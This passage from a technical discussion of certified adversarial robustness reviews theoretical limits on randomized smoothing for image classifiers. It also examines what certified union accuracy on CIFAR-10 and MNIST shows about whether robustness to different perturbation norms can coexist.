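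Yang and colleagues reached a similar limit even for noise that differs from image to image. If a smoothing method uses only the share of votes and keeps distant images distinguishable, its certified L*p* radius can grow no faster than

$$\min\big(1,\;d^{\,1/p-1/2}\big).$$

The L-infinity radius that randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise can certify shrinks like 1/√*d*, where *d* is the input dimension, while the L1 and L2 radii stay constant. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that the radius depends on *d* in about the same way for noise drawn independently for each pixel as for Gaussian noise.

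These theorems describe how the required noise grows with dimension, but they give weak bounds for any particular image size. For a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with the top class getting 90% of a two-way vote, the inequality by Blum and colleagues requires an average noise level of only about 0.03. They didn't try to find the best constants, so noise levels between 0.03 and the 1.36 that Gaussian noise needs have not been ruled out.

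These proofs are not evidence of a conflict in photographs, because they don't involve a data distribution. They require a guarantee that holds for every base classifier, including one built to fail, and a real network may be far more robust than can be proved from its votes. Other proof methods show this directly. The L-infinity specialist that Jiang and colleagues trained has a certified accuracy of 36.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Yang and colleagues also mention that smoothing can get around the limit by collecting more information about the base classifier, but this takes about 100 times as long.

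### Exclusion at small and usual budgets

A certified union accuracy above chance shows that two perturbation types are not mutually exclusive, and no future attack can overturn that result. One CURE network has a certified union accuracy of 29.3% on CIFAR-10, so its average accuracy across the two types is at least 29.3%, while guessing would give 10%. With about 1,000 images in the certified evaluation, sampling error can't explain the difference. L-infinity changes of 8/255 and L2 changes of 0.5, the usual budgets, are therefore not mutually exclusive on these photographs.

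The L1 budget in that result is only 1, a twelfth of the usual 12. It adds little to the other two budgets, because any L1 change of that size spread evenly over four or more values already lies inside the L2 ball. Neither MMR-Universal nor CURE has a certified result at an L1 budget of 12. Smoothing does not fill this gap, because uniform noise would have to span at least −12 to 12. At the usual L1 budget, the evidence that robustness to one perturbation type does not rule out robustness to another still comes from testing models against attacks.

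Certificates also show that the unavoidable loss in accuracy is at most 100% minus the certified union accuracy. On MNIST at the smaller budgets, this bound is at most 2.5 points, apart from sampling error. At the larger CIFAR-10 budgets, it is 70.7 points, which is too loose to establish whether any loss is unavoidable on photographs.
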